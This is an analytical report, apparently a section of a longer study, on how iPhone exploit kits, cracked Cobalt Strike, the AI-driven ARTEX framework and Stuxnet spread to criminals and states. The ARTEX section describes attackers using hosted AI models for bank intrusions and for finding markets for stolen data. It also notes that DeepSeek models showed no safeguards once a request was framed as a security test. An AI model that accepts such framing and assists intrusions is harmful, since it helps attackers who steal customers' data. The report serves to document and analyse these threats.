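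### Who made Coruna

iVerify believes that a state almost certainly built Coruna, very likely the United States, and that someone leaked or stole it and then resold it. The native English fits that theory, but it would also fit a developer in Britain or Australia.

Another clue is Operation Triangulation, an iPhone hacking campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Two of Coruna's exploits, Photon and Gallium, attack flaws that were zero-days in that campaign. This overlap alone is weak evidence, since anyone could write new exploits for the flaws once they were public. But according to an analysis on SecHub's *Coruna* page, Coruna is the framework used in Operation Triangulation. If so, someone was already attacking phones with a version of it by 2023, well before Google first saw it.

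### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

One known theft could explain how Coruna leaked. Peter Williams, the general manager who sold exploit components to a Russian broker, stole them between about 2022 and 2025 using his access to his employer's secure network, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The contractor was Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US and allied governments, and the broker was Operation Zero, although the department names neither in its announcements. Williams sent the broker the files encrypted.

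Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying a maximum of ten years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. The Treasury and the State Department took action against the Russian broker and its operators on the day of the sentence, 24 February 2026. Google and iVerify published their reports on Coruna a week later.

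The most specific link between the two cases comes from former Trenchant employees, who told journalists that Coruna came at least partly from their company. They based this partly on the code names in the kit. The dates also fit, because the newest version of iOS that Coruna attacks came out in December 2023, in the middle of the period when Williams was stealing. Coruna also went to a suspected Russian group, and the broker advertises the Russian government as a customer.

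Other evidence fits this account less well or is missing. Neither of the department's announcements mentions Coruna or iPhones. Williams admitted to stealing eight components, whereas Coruna has 23 exploits, and nobody has published a list that would allow a comparison. Google first saw a surveillance company's customer using Coruna, and saw the suspected Russian group using it months later. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread.

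Even if the former employees are right about who wrote Coruna, that doesn't establish how it got out. Trenchant could have sold the kit to an allied government that lost it, or another insider could have taken it. A firm answer would require evidence that the files Williams sent match the code Google found, and prosecutors have not released any.

Prosecutors have also been inconsistent about the harm. In October 2025, Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said the stolen exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". At the sentencing four months later, Pirro spoke only of the access the tools would have given Russia.

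### DarkSword and its first buyers

In November 2025, while Coruna was spreading, Google's researchers found a second kit, DarkSword. It attacks iOS 18.4 to 18.7 through six flaws, three of which were zero-days when attackers used them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes the kit's users up to March 2026.

| First seen | User | Victims in | Payload |
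|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | UNC6748, which Google has not linked to any country | Saudi Arabia | GHOSTKNIFE, which copies messages and location history and can record sound |
| Late November 2025 | Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company | Turkey, then Malaysia | GHOSTSABER, which copies files and runs further code |
| December 2025 | UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Ukraine | GHOSTBLADE, which copies messages, passwords and wallet data |

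DarkSword's makers wrote the whole chain and its payloads in JavaScript, so they didn't have to bypass the iOS protections against unapproved compiled code. Google found the individual exploits sophisticated but the framework around them cruder than Coruna's.

The users evidently started from the same delivery code and modified it, though some of them did not fully understand it. UNC6748 tried to add support for newer phones, but its code loaded the same exploit whichever version it detected. UNC6353 kept a line that marks a phone as already visited, but left out the check that used the mark. A Russian comment beside the line translates roughly as "if uid is still needed, just install it". Google infers that the group didn't know whether the rest of the kit required the line.

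Google believes that DarkSword's developers also wrote GHOSTBLADE. If so, UNC6353 received the exploits, delivery code and payload from one supplier, added mainly the hacked Ukrainian websites, and may not have needed to understand much about how the code worked. PARS Defense did more work of its own. It encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone and added stricter tests of each device.

### After the code reached GitHub

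In March 2026 a version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. On 27 March, nine days after Google's report, News Radio 1190 KEX published *Millions of iPhone Users Vulnerable After Hacking Tool Posted Online* (2026). *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (Vicens, 2026) also gives a figure in the millions. Both figures are for phones the tool could have attacked, not phones that had been infected.

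According to the Russian journalist Antipov's *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub* (2026), DarkSword's code reached GitHub by accident, and by August seven or eight independent groups were using it. Because a group that downloads a kit from GitHub has no seller to ask for help, DarkSword is better evidence than Coruna that outsiders can use a finished iPhone kit without its makers.

By the autumn, criminals had built a distribution business around both kits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a group that buys online advertisements and attacks the iPhone of anyone who taps one. Between 12 May and 17 November, Roshan and Stein, of the ad-security company Confiant, tied more than 480 advertising domains to the group, which had targets in over 47 countries.

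The group used kits that others had written. It supplied the advertising accounts, landing pages that hide their purpose from inspectors, and a program that reads each phone's iOS version and picks a matching kit. In mid-November one of the group's servers exposed some of its source code. The code showed that the operators built a separate payload for each sales channel so they could credit each stolen wallet to the channel that brought in the victim.

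The exposed code also named two other kits. SilkPath, according to a comment, "fills post-Coruna gap", which presumably means it covers the iOS versions between Coruna's range and DarkSword's. GhostWave targets phones patched against DarkSword and reuses DarkSword's loader. Roshan and Stein did not find the exploit files for either kit, so the code shows that the group meant to reach newer phones, but not how many it could break into.

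Other criminals put the kits on websites that people already visited:

- On 16 November an attacker planted code in scripts that at least 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC and Zoom, load from a company called Optimizely. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) traces the first case to 04:21 and the start of the clean-up to about 20:40 the same day. The code also stole card details, and the firm that analysed it reported no iPhone takeovers.
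- From 10 November at least 3,821 Philippine casino sites loaded an invisible frame that sent older iPhones to Coruna or DarkSword. The operators had registered the frame's address less than six hours before the first site used it, according to ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026). Their code reported back whether each exploit had worked.
- An advertisement on Instagram delivered a variant of DarkSword while the user was only scrolling, as iVerify's Parker (2026), in *Half-Click Attacks*, describes. Advertising platforms let buyers choose an audience by device and iOS version, so an attacker can pay to reach only the phones that the exploit works on.

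Criminals also kept developing the payload. In October, *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data* (Jungco, 2026) described a version called P7, which steals the passwords stored on the phone and accepts remote commands.

State hackers used the kit after its publication too. The French security company Sekoia found a campaign in mid-October that delivered DarkSword through hacked websites and a Ukrainian web analytics service. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) connects the campaign with APT29, a group linked to Russia. The hacked sites included a Bulgarian military site and the site of an American chemical industry trade association. Sekoia could not tell whether the hackers wanted particular visitors or were collecting data from every unpatched phone to sort later.

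### How many phones

iVerify published infection rates on 10 November 2026. It found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans among consumers who used its free check, and 0.7 per 1,000 on company phones. About three quarters of the infections came from criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest included commercial spyware such as Pegasus. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, quotes the company's co-founder Rocky Cole, who would not say exactly how many devices it had checked but put the number in the hundreds of thousands. At that rate the consumer sample would contain somewhere between two hundred and a thousand infected phones.

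The rate can't be applied directly to all iPhones. People who run a spyware check may have a reason to suspect an infection, which would make the rate too high. Infections that erase their traces would make it too low.

iVerify also estimates 65 infections a year at a Fortune 500 company with 61,000 employees, a figure that appears in Antipov (2026), in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*. Multiplying 61,000 by the consumer rate gives 65, so iVerify seems to have used that rate and not its own lower one for company phones, which would give about 43. Nor is a rate per scan the same thing as a rate per year. The finding about who is responsible is more useful than the totals. In this sample, criminals with second-hand tools accounted for more infections than governments did.

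### A market in used exploits

Google concluded from how Coruna changed hands that there is "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". iVerify says that about half a dozen toolkits for taking over iPhones are circulating on this market at any time. The company sells protection against these toolkits and doesn't list them, but Coruna, DarkSword and the two kits named in MoldyRoost's code make its number plausible.

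Someone who resells an exploit still has a copy, so the surveillance company's customer, or whoever else passed Coruna on, could have kept using it. Each sale adds another party who can resell the exploit or get caught using it, and once researchers discover it, the software's maker can fix the flaw. Sellers therefore have reason to charge early buyers more than later ones.

Nobody has published what any buyer paid for Coruna. The closest figure comes from the Williams case, where the broker promised an average of at most about $500,000 per component, including support.

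Patches reduce an exploit's value much faster for a spy than for a thief. A spy usually wants one particular person, and the exploit fails if that person has updated the phone. A thief can attack everyone who opens a page and steal from those whose phones are still vulnerable. Apple fixed the flaw behind Coruna's newest browser exploit on 22 January 2024. Google first saw the exploit thirteen months later, and saw thieves using it almost two years after the fix. The exploit was not a zero-day in any of its recorded uses. The difference in value may explain why old exploits pass from spies to criminals, though no seller has confirmed this.

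DarkSword lost its value to spies sooner. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3, before the GitHub posting. An attacker needs every link in the chain, so a phone could be protected before the last fix. According to Google, versions 18.7.2 and 26.1 fixed both of the iOS kernel flaws that DarkSword uses, so either update should have stopped the chain that Google described. In the Philippine casino network, phones running any version of iOS 26 received no exploit.

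### Why so many phones stayed exposed

Most owners of vulnerable phones had a fix available but had not installed it. iVerify attributes the lower rate on company phones partly to employers who force their staff to update. Nobody forces ordinary owners to update, and these attacks gave them little warning, since the victim only has to open a web page. GHOSTKNIFE and GHOSTBLADE delete the phone's crash reports, which an investigator might otherwise use to spot the attack. Apple notifies people it believes spies have targeted, but according to Antipov's account of iVerify's research, people with confirmed Coruna or DarkSword infections had received no such notice.

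Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote in late November 2026 that "iPhone users are being hacked on a massive scale", and the company began warning everyone on an old version of iOS. On 30 November WhatsApp announced stronger measures. It will log out users whose phones show signs of an attack and, over the following weeks, require everyone with a vulnerable version to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). Neither company named the tools used in the attacks, but the outlet infers that they are probably kits like Coruna and DarkSword, an inference that fits the methods described.

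WhatsApp's measure could be more effective than another warning, because owners who ignore it can no longer use the app. It will also cut off people who cannot update, such as those whose phones are too old for the fixed version.

### Attempts to restrain the trade

Governments have tried to limit both the sale and the use of such tools. In 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks in which governments and companies try to agree on rules for the spyware industry. Google takes part and mentions the talks in both of its reports, alongside the US government's limits on its own use of spyware.

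Rules of this kind could affect the first stages of the path that Coruna and DarkSword took. A surveillance company that wants respectable customers has a reason to vet its buyers and cut off any who pass its tools on. PARS Defense is an identifiable company, so a government could refuse it a licence or a contract. The sanctions on Operation Zero, a broker, apply similar pressure, although a broker that sells to the Russian government may not need American banks.

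Criminals such as UNC6691 do not attend the talks and hold no licence that could be revoked. The process also does nothing about kits already in circulation. The DarkSword code had been public for more than seven months when attackers placed it behind the Philippine casino sites.

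## Cobalt Strike: a commercial security program copied by criminals

Cobalt Strike has been an ordinary commercial product since 2012, unlike the iPhone exploits that surveillance companies sell to a few customers and try to keep secret. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, and Cobalt Strike lets those testers imitate a real intruder. The American software company Fortra bought the program in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

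Testers use Cobalt Strike mainly after they have got into one machine. It leaves a small program there that reports to a server the tester controls and waits for instructions. The tester can use that server to explore the network, try to reach other machines and see whether the client's security staff notice. None of this depends on a single flaw, so no patch can stop the program the way Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue. Cybersecurity Dive reports that criminals and state hackers use copies as testers do, to communicate with machines they have entered and to keep their access.

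### Vetting buyers and checking licences

To keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, the seller vetted customers before selling them a licence, and the program checked that the licence was valid.

Vetting controls only who gets a copy from the seller. A customer can pass the copy on or have it stolen, and then only the licence check prevents others from using it. That check is a few lines of code inside the program, so a skilled programmer who has a copy can remove it. The cracked copy then works for anyone, so only one person has to do the cracking. The Record reports that criminals downloaded pirated versions from illegal marketplaces.

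In November 2020 someone posted on GitHub what appeared to be the source code of Cobalt Strike 4.0. A researcher who examined it thought somebody had reconstructed it from the compiled program and removed the licence check. If so, that person needed only a copy of the product, which the seller had to give every customer, and did not have to break into the seller's network.

Most of the copies that criminals used were old versions. Fortra says it keeps updating the program's controls to make cracking harder, but updates don't affect cracked copies of earlier versions. Security companies have had longer to learn how to recognise old versions, but these still work against organisations that aren't looking for them.

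### How much criminals used it

Proofpoint reported in 2021 that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161 per cent between 2019 and 2020 in the campaigns it tracked. Groups that Proofpoint could identify ran about two thirds of the campaigns from 2016 to 2018, but only 15 per cent of those from 2019 onwards. This is consistent with the tool spreading from a few established groups to many others, though some of the unidentified attackers may have been established groups that hid better. Proofpoint mainly protects email, so it would have missed many attacks that began in other ways.

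Microsoft reports that hackers used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. This figure counts attempts, not successful infections.

One of the most damaging known cases is the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public hospitals. The attackers used a cracked older version of Cobalt Strike. According to Microsoft, by the time they demanded a ransom they controlled more than 80 per cent of the organisation's IT system and had forced over 100,000 staff offline. The attackers also needed a way in and a program to lock the files, and a different control tool might have worked just as well.

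State hackers used the program too, as SecurityWeek notes, so not every copy found on the internet belonged to a criminal.

### Why criminals did not write their own

A competent programmer can write a tool that controls other people's computers, and many criminals have done so. Using a ready-made platform instead lowers their costs and the skill they need to start, according to an editor's note in SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023).

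Cobalt Strike was especially useful to criminals because it was made for customers its developers would never meet. The program had to work on networks the developers had never seen, and they documented it so that customers could use it without help. Peter Williams's Russian buyer paid extra for follow-on support, whereas a criminal with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike could rely on the manual. Many legitimate testers also know the program, which makes it easier for a gang to find a recruit who needs no training.

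Cobalt Strike's popularity also helps criminals hide. A company that finds the program on its network may be looking at a security test it paid for, and an investigator can learn little about an intruder from a tool that thousands of people use.

The integration barrier was low because the seller had already done the integration work. Hardware coupling hardly existed, since the program runs on an ordinary rented server and on the victims' own computers. This left licensing as the main barrier to criminals, and licensing depends on users' willingness to comply or on code that they can alter.

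### Taking the copies offline

In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share information about cyber threats, obtained a US court order against criminals who used Cobalt Strike. SANS reports that the order let the three organisations seize internet domains linked to criminal use. Microsoft had taken legal action against criminals' servers before, usually to disrupt one family of malicious programs. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* calls this operation larger and more complex because it aimed to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product wherever criminals had put them.

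The plan exploited the program's one dependence on outside infrastructure. A cracked copy works without Fortra's permission, but the machines it infects must be able to connect to the criminal's server. A court or a complaint can reach the companies that rent out that server and register its address, even if nobody can find the criminal.

Police forces used the same weak point in Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. It ended with a week of action in late June 2024. According to Fortra, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. Forces from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States took part, and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated the work.

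In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between spotting a copy and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits the speed largely to an automated process that identifies a copy, verifies it and notifies the hosting company.

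### Did criminals stop?

The Record, SecurityWeek, Cybersecurity Dive and Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* all took the 80 per cent figure from Fortra. Fortra's announcement does not give the number of copies at the start or the end, or explain how they were counted. The company also has an interest in showing that criminals are abandoning its product.

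Even if the count is right, it covers only visible copies. Criminals who knew that Fortra was searching for their servers had good reason to hide them better, and hidden copies would make the fall look larger than it was. A criminal whose server is taken down still has the software and can install it on another, so Fortra keeps sending notices and watching for copies that reappear.

Still, some real decline seems likely. A criminal who loses a server within a week also loses contact with every machine that reported to it, and has to pay for a new server and start again. Few would put up with that if another tool did the same job.

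In 2022, before the court order, Microsoft researchers described both state hackers and ransomware criminals adopting Sliver, a free program written for security testers that does much the same work as Cobalt Strike. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists other free remote-control programs, including VShell and AdaptixC2, among the tools that intruders installed. These programs are functional substitutes, meaning they do the restricted product's job without a criminal having to steal or crack anything.

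Criminals more likely switched tools than gave up, but nobody has published a count of all such tools before and after the crackdown, which would settle the question. The crackdown may still have helped by delaying attacks or forcing some gangs to use less familiar tools. But a company can protect only its own program. Fortra had lawyers, trademarks and a reason to act, while no seller was losing money on the free substitutes.

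### ARTEX, which did not have to leak

A Chinese developer who uses the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 without trying to restrict it. Like Cobalt Strike, it is meant for authorised testing, but an AI system carries out most of the testing. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that a person gives it a target and an objective, one AI agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out with ordinary security tools and record their findings in a shared store.

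ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so it sends prompts to whichever outside model the user chooses, such as Claude, ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Some press reports have confused how ARTEX spread. TechRadar headlined its article *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, although the article itself says that the developer released the program. The article drew on research by Censys, a company that maps the internet, whose own account, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), calls the program open-source. Nobody stole the program, but people running it had left their consoles exposed, along with 32 folders of files on the same machines.

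Censys found 1,465 servers with such a console in early November. About 650 of them belonged to two sets of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 distinct installations. Censys also found at least one tool common in attacks, such as Cobalt Strike, VShell or AdaptixC2, on 155 of the servers, about a tenth of the total, but stressed that not every installation was malicious. The FBI put the number of exposed consoles at more than 1,600. The true number of users is probably higher than any scan can find, because the console works without being open to the internet.

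ARTEX only partly replaces Cobalt Strike. It finds weaknesses and breaks in, but it does not come with a traditional system for controlling infected machines, so, according to Cisco Talos, its users add one. Some still chose Cobalt Strike twenty months after Fortra announced the 80 per cent fall.

### Who used ARTEX, and for what

The FBI dates malicious use to August 2026 at the latest, within weeks of the release. In the best-documented case, an attacker targeted South Korean banks from late September to early October. The security firm CrowdStrike described the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker got into one bank through a loan inquiry service for brokers and into another through a mobile system for employees. Shinhan Bank said that the personal information of about 25,000 customers was compromised. The FBI later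 put the campaign's total at about 67,000 people.

CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) gives two reasons for this, the Chinese origin of ARTEX and prompts written in Chinese. The first reason is weak, since anyone could download ARTEX. The prompts are better evidence, as are the attacker's requests to Claude for help finding places where people sell Korean data. In another session, someone asked Claude to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details are probably the attacker's own, but a man who answered the telephone number in its report said he knew nothing about the matter.

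The attacker left prompts, session histories and settings in publicly accessible folders, where Censys says they had been since mid-August. An operator this careless still took data from banks, which supports the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex intrusions. It does not prove that view, because the attacker describes himself as a security researcher and may have had training.

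Other users were far from novices:

- Microsoft linked a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with China, to intrusions at customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The group used ARTEX to automate much of the work, and in some cases got privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says the compromise opened the way to more than 2,250 further organisations' accounts.
- CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) concerns another group with links to China. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, summarises the findings: from 17 October the group went after more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, with a human directing the agents.

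The two groups' targets and CrowdStrike's espionage label suggest that they work for the Chinese state. If they do, their results count as state use of ARTEX. They were skilled and patient before ARTEX existed, and the tool mainly let them run more attacks at once. The Korean case is better evidence about nonstate actors, but it is only one case.

ARTEX also has limits. The FBI describes its traffic as noisy enough to set off alarms, and security software blocked some attempts to move from a first machine to the servers that control a network. But the FBI worries that the attack may be over before anyone responds.

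### Withdrawing a tool that is already public

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report on the banks, the developer said that the tool was for authorised testing only and took the code off GitHub. The program's page already carried a warning not to try it on live systems. A paid version, ARTEX PRO, remains, and copies, translations and renamed versions of the free one still circulate. VAPOR PANDA's 11-day campaign began nine days after the developer removed the code.

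Fortra could at least argue in court that criminals had no right to its program. Autumn-27 had given the program away, so criminals did not have to crack it to get a copy.

ARTEX depends on an AI model, which its users usually don't own. In one intrusion, VAPOR PANDA's agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, or word fragments, for planning alone. A company that runs a model can refuse such requests or close the account, so it could be a point of control, much like the hosting companies in Operation Morpheus. But the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and capable enough, and showed no observable safeguards once the user described the work as a security test.

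## Stuxnet: sabotage code built for one plant

Cobalt Strike works on almost any company's network, but Stuxnet was built to damage the machinery at one site, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Anyone has been able to get a copy of Stuxnet since 2010, but no nonstate actor is publicly known to have used its sabotage code against another plant.

Iran enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers, ran the valves and motors. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers. Stuxnet spread among Windows computers until it reached one used to program the controllers, then changed the controllers' code.

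### How it got out

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version that was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. Someone submitted a sample of that version in 2007 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code, but antivirus companies took another six years to recognise it.

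Ralph Langner, a German consultant on the security of industrial control systems, thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried Stuxnet out on their laptops and connected these to the networks of their other clients, whose own contractors spread it further. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), he rejects the best-known account of the escape, in which a programming error let Stuxnet jump from an infected controller to an engineer's laptop and from there to the internet. An infected controller could not pass Stuxnet on because it held only the payload, without the code that infects Windows. Stuxnet could move only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on USB sticks.

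Stuxnet's records support this account. Each copy kept a list of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) uses these lists to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec attributes the spread of these infections across 1,800 network domains to the five organisations' work with partners. By 29 September 2010 the company had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran.

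The makers seem to have accepted this spread because they needed it to reach computers that were not connected to the internet. Stuxnet sent them the name and address of each infected machine that could contact their servers, so they could follow its progress, but they had no way to remove it from a controller. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connection to those servers, and the copies kept running without instructions.

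Langner treats Stuxnet as an American operation and notes that several senior officials boasted about it to a New York Times reporter. Once the code was loose, studying it required no special access. Langner's firm downloaded a copy and spent three years analyzing it.

### How the payload recognised Natanz

Before it changed anything, Stuxnet compared the equipment it found with the equipment at Natanz. It looked for two models of Siemens controller, each with a particular set of devices attached. At Natanz, the larger model managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, groups of 164 centrifuges that pass uranium gas along in stages. The smaller model set the motor speeds in a single cascade. Stuxnet also checked for motors running at extremely high speeds, like those of the Natanz centrifuges, which normally turned 63,000 times a minute.

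If the equipment did not match, the payload did nothing. Owners of infected computers elsewhere had to remove the worm, but their machinery kept running normally.

Stuxnet attacked each of the two controller models in a different way. The older attack closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, while the control room saw normal readings that Stuxnet had recorded earlier. The newer one, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Langner believes the makers wanted to wear the rotors out early, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own machines, and estimates that this set the Iranian programme back by two years. The real effect is uncertain, because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected and this model of centrifuge often broke on its own.

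The valve attack fitted its target so closely that small changes could defeat it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which Langner says would have made the attack useless. A perfect stolen copy of the payload would therefore have stopped working within a few years, even at Natanz.

### What the makers had to know and test

Symantec speculates about how Stuxnet was built. Engineers configure every industrial site differently, so the makers would first have needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or an earlier spying program may have stolen. They would then have needed a test set-up with the same controllers and attached devices. Symantec thinks the job took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers. The makers also used digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, to make their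 files look like legitimate drivers.

Langner thinks the makers must have tested the attack on a working cascade with real uranium gas in it, because changes in pressure and speed affect an empty centrifuge quite differently from a full one. He concludes that such a test bed is out of reach for organised criminals and terrorists. Someone who studies the code can see which valves it closed, but it contains no instructions for choosing the right valves in a different plant, so they would have to repeat the research and testing.

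Writing the Windows half of the program required far less secret knowledge. Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, but the security magazine Hakin9 had published details of one of them in April 2009, more than a year before anyone discovered Stuxnet.

### The flaw that criminals did reuse

One of the four flaws was in how Windows handled shortcuts, the small files that show an icon and point to another program. A user who merely opened a folder containing a malicious shortcut would set off the attacker's code. The flaw affected the common versions of Windows and didn't depend on any particular machinery, so it appealed to a wide range of attackers, as EternalBlue did seven years later.

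Criminals were already exploiting the flaw when Microsoft patched it on 2 August 2010. Sality, a worm not aimed at centrifuges, spread by planting malicious shortcuts in shared folders. According to eWeek's *Malware Writers Targeted Patched Windows Shortcut Bug in August*, three of the 20 most common malicious programs on Kaspersky's list that month involved the flaw. Kaspersky's *The echo of Stuxnet* and *Attacks with Exploits* give later counts.

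| Period | What Kaspersky counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Programs in its top 20 that involved the flaw | 3 |
| November 2013 to June 2014 | Detections of exploits for the flaw | More than 50 million, on more than 19 million computers |
| 2015 | Users who met this exploit, among all users attacked with any exploit | 27% of 5.5 million, or about 1.5 million |
| 2016 | The same | 24.68% of 4.3 million, or about 1.1 million |

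The second entry on Kaspersky's 2015 list, a family of Android exploits, reached only 11 per cent. DShield's *Highlights from the 2016 HPE Annual Cyber Threat Report* notes that the American company HPE, working from its own data, also ranked the shortcut flaw as the most exploited of 2014 and 2015.

These numbers overstate how many people were attacking. SecurityWeek's *Four-Year Old Flaw Exploited by Stuxnet Still Targeted* warns that not every detection is a separate attack. Kaspersky suspects that programs using the flaw keep recreating their files on networks nobody has cleaned, much as WannaCry does. The fall from 19 million computers to 1.5 million users may also be misleading, because Kaspersky may have counted differently in the two studies. Most of the detections in 2013 and 2014 came from computers running Windows XP, and over 42 per cent came from Vietnam, where many people still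 used XP.

Spies also used the flaw. The NSA-linked Equation Group did so in 2008, before Stuxnet, and Hacking Team later built it into its spyware, which could then copy itself from USB sticks. Microsoft did not fully fix the flaw until March 2015.

### Expectations of copies

Warnings that terrorists would soon copy Stuxnet began almost as soon as people understood what it was. In October 2011 researchers at a Budapest university found Duqu, a program with much of its code nearly identical to Stuxnet's. The subtitle of Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, 2011) called it "The precursor to the next Stuxnet", but Duqu collected information and contained no code for industrial equipment. *W32.Duqu* concluded that Duqu's creators had either written Stuxnet or had access to its source code. Outsiders had only the compiled program, so the closest known relative of Stuxnet came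 from insiders.

Langner made the most careful case for expecting copies. He granted that criminals could not repeat the attack on Natanz, but thought they would not need to. Power stations and water plants mostly use standard equipment from a few manufacturers, so an attack that works on one may work on many. Somebody could package the difficult parts into tools for less skilled people. Copycats would also save money by not hiding their attacks, since disguise had accounted for more than half of Stuxnet's development cost by Langner's estimate. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, called Langner's study definitive and repeated its warning that Stuxnet gave future attackers a blueprint. Langner said he did not know why no enemy of the United States had already launched a similar attack.

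### States attacked industrial equipment

Governments continued to attack machinery after Stuxnet. The US indictment over NotPetya also accuses the Russian officers of attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016.

In April 2026 American agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran, the country Stuxnet had attacked, were disrupting controllers in several sectors of US infrastructure. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and others, 2026) describes how the intruders reached controllers over the internet, tampered with the files that hold the controllers' programs and altered the data on operators' screens. TechRadar's *US agencies warn Iranian hackers are targeting American critical infrastructure* reports that some victims lost money. The April warning covered controllers made by Rockwell Automation.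 On 22 July the agencies extended it to Schneider Electric and Siemens and added advice on finding malicious changes in shared blocks of controller code.

Some of this resembles Stuxnet. Langner had listed altered blocks of shared code and false readings among the lessons attackers could take from it. Copia's *Reading the Two Summer 2026 PLC Joint Advisories Together* adds that the intruders overrode safety instructions while the rest of the program kept running. The resemblance does not prove that anyone worked from Stuxnet's code, since an attacker who knows controllers could arrive at the same methods. The Iranian hackers had an easier way in than Stuxnet's makers, because their victims had connected the controllers to the internet.

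### Activists found an easier way in

The clearest examples of attacks on industrial equipment by people outside government come from activists who support Russia. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA and others, 2025) describes how they work. They search the internet for control screens set up for remote access and get in with a default or weak password, or with none. They then change settings, switch off alarms or lock the operator out, and record the screen for a video. They usually research the company only after the break-in, whereas Stuxnet's makers studied Natanz beforehand.

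The activists have hit water, food and energy sites, and caused physical damage at some of them. They claimed intrusions at a European wastewater plant in October 2023 and at two American dairy farms a month later. The agencies say these groups often misunderstand the processes they are trying to disrupt, cannot predict what their changes will do, and regularly exaggerate their results, so their videos are poor evidence of harm. But even a small intrusion may force an operator to send staff to a site and spend days restoring its settings.

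Some of the groups are only partly nonstate:

- Cyber Army of Russia Reborn probably began in 2022 with support from a unit of Russian military intelligence, which likely paid for some of its tools.
- NoName057(16) was, in the agencies' judgement, a covert project of an organisation set up on the Kremlin's behalf.
- Z-Pentest broke away in September 2024, after administrators of the first group grew unhappy with the money and support they were getting. It works separately from military intelligence.
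- Sector16, a group of novices, appeared in January 2025 and learned alongside Z-Pentest. It may have had indirect state support.

Z-Pentest is the best evidence of what activists can do by themselves, and it kept using the same crude method. The state funding had gone mainly to tools that flood websites with traffic, which would not have taught anyone to run a water plant. The methods spread easily between groups because they require little knowledge. Within months of its founding, Sector16 was posting intrusions it claimed as its own.

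### The warnings of 2026

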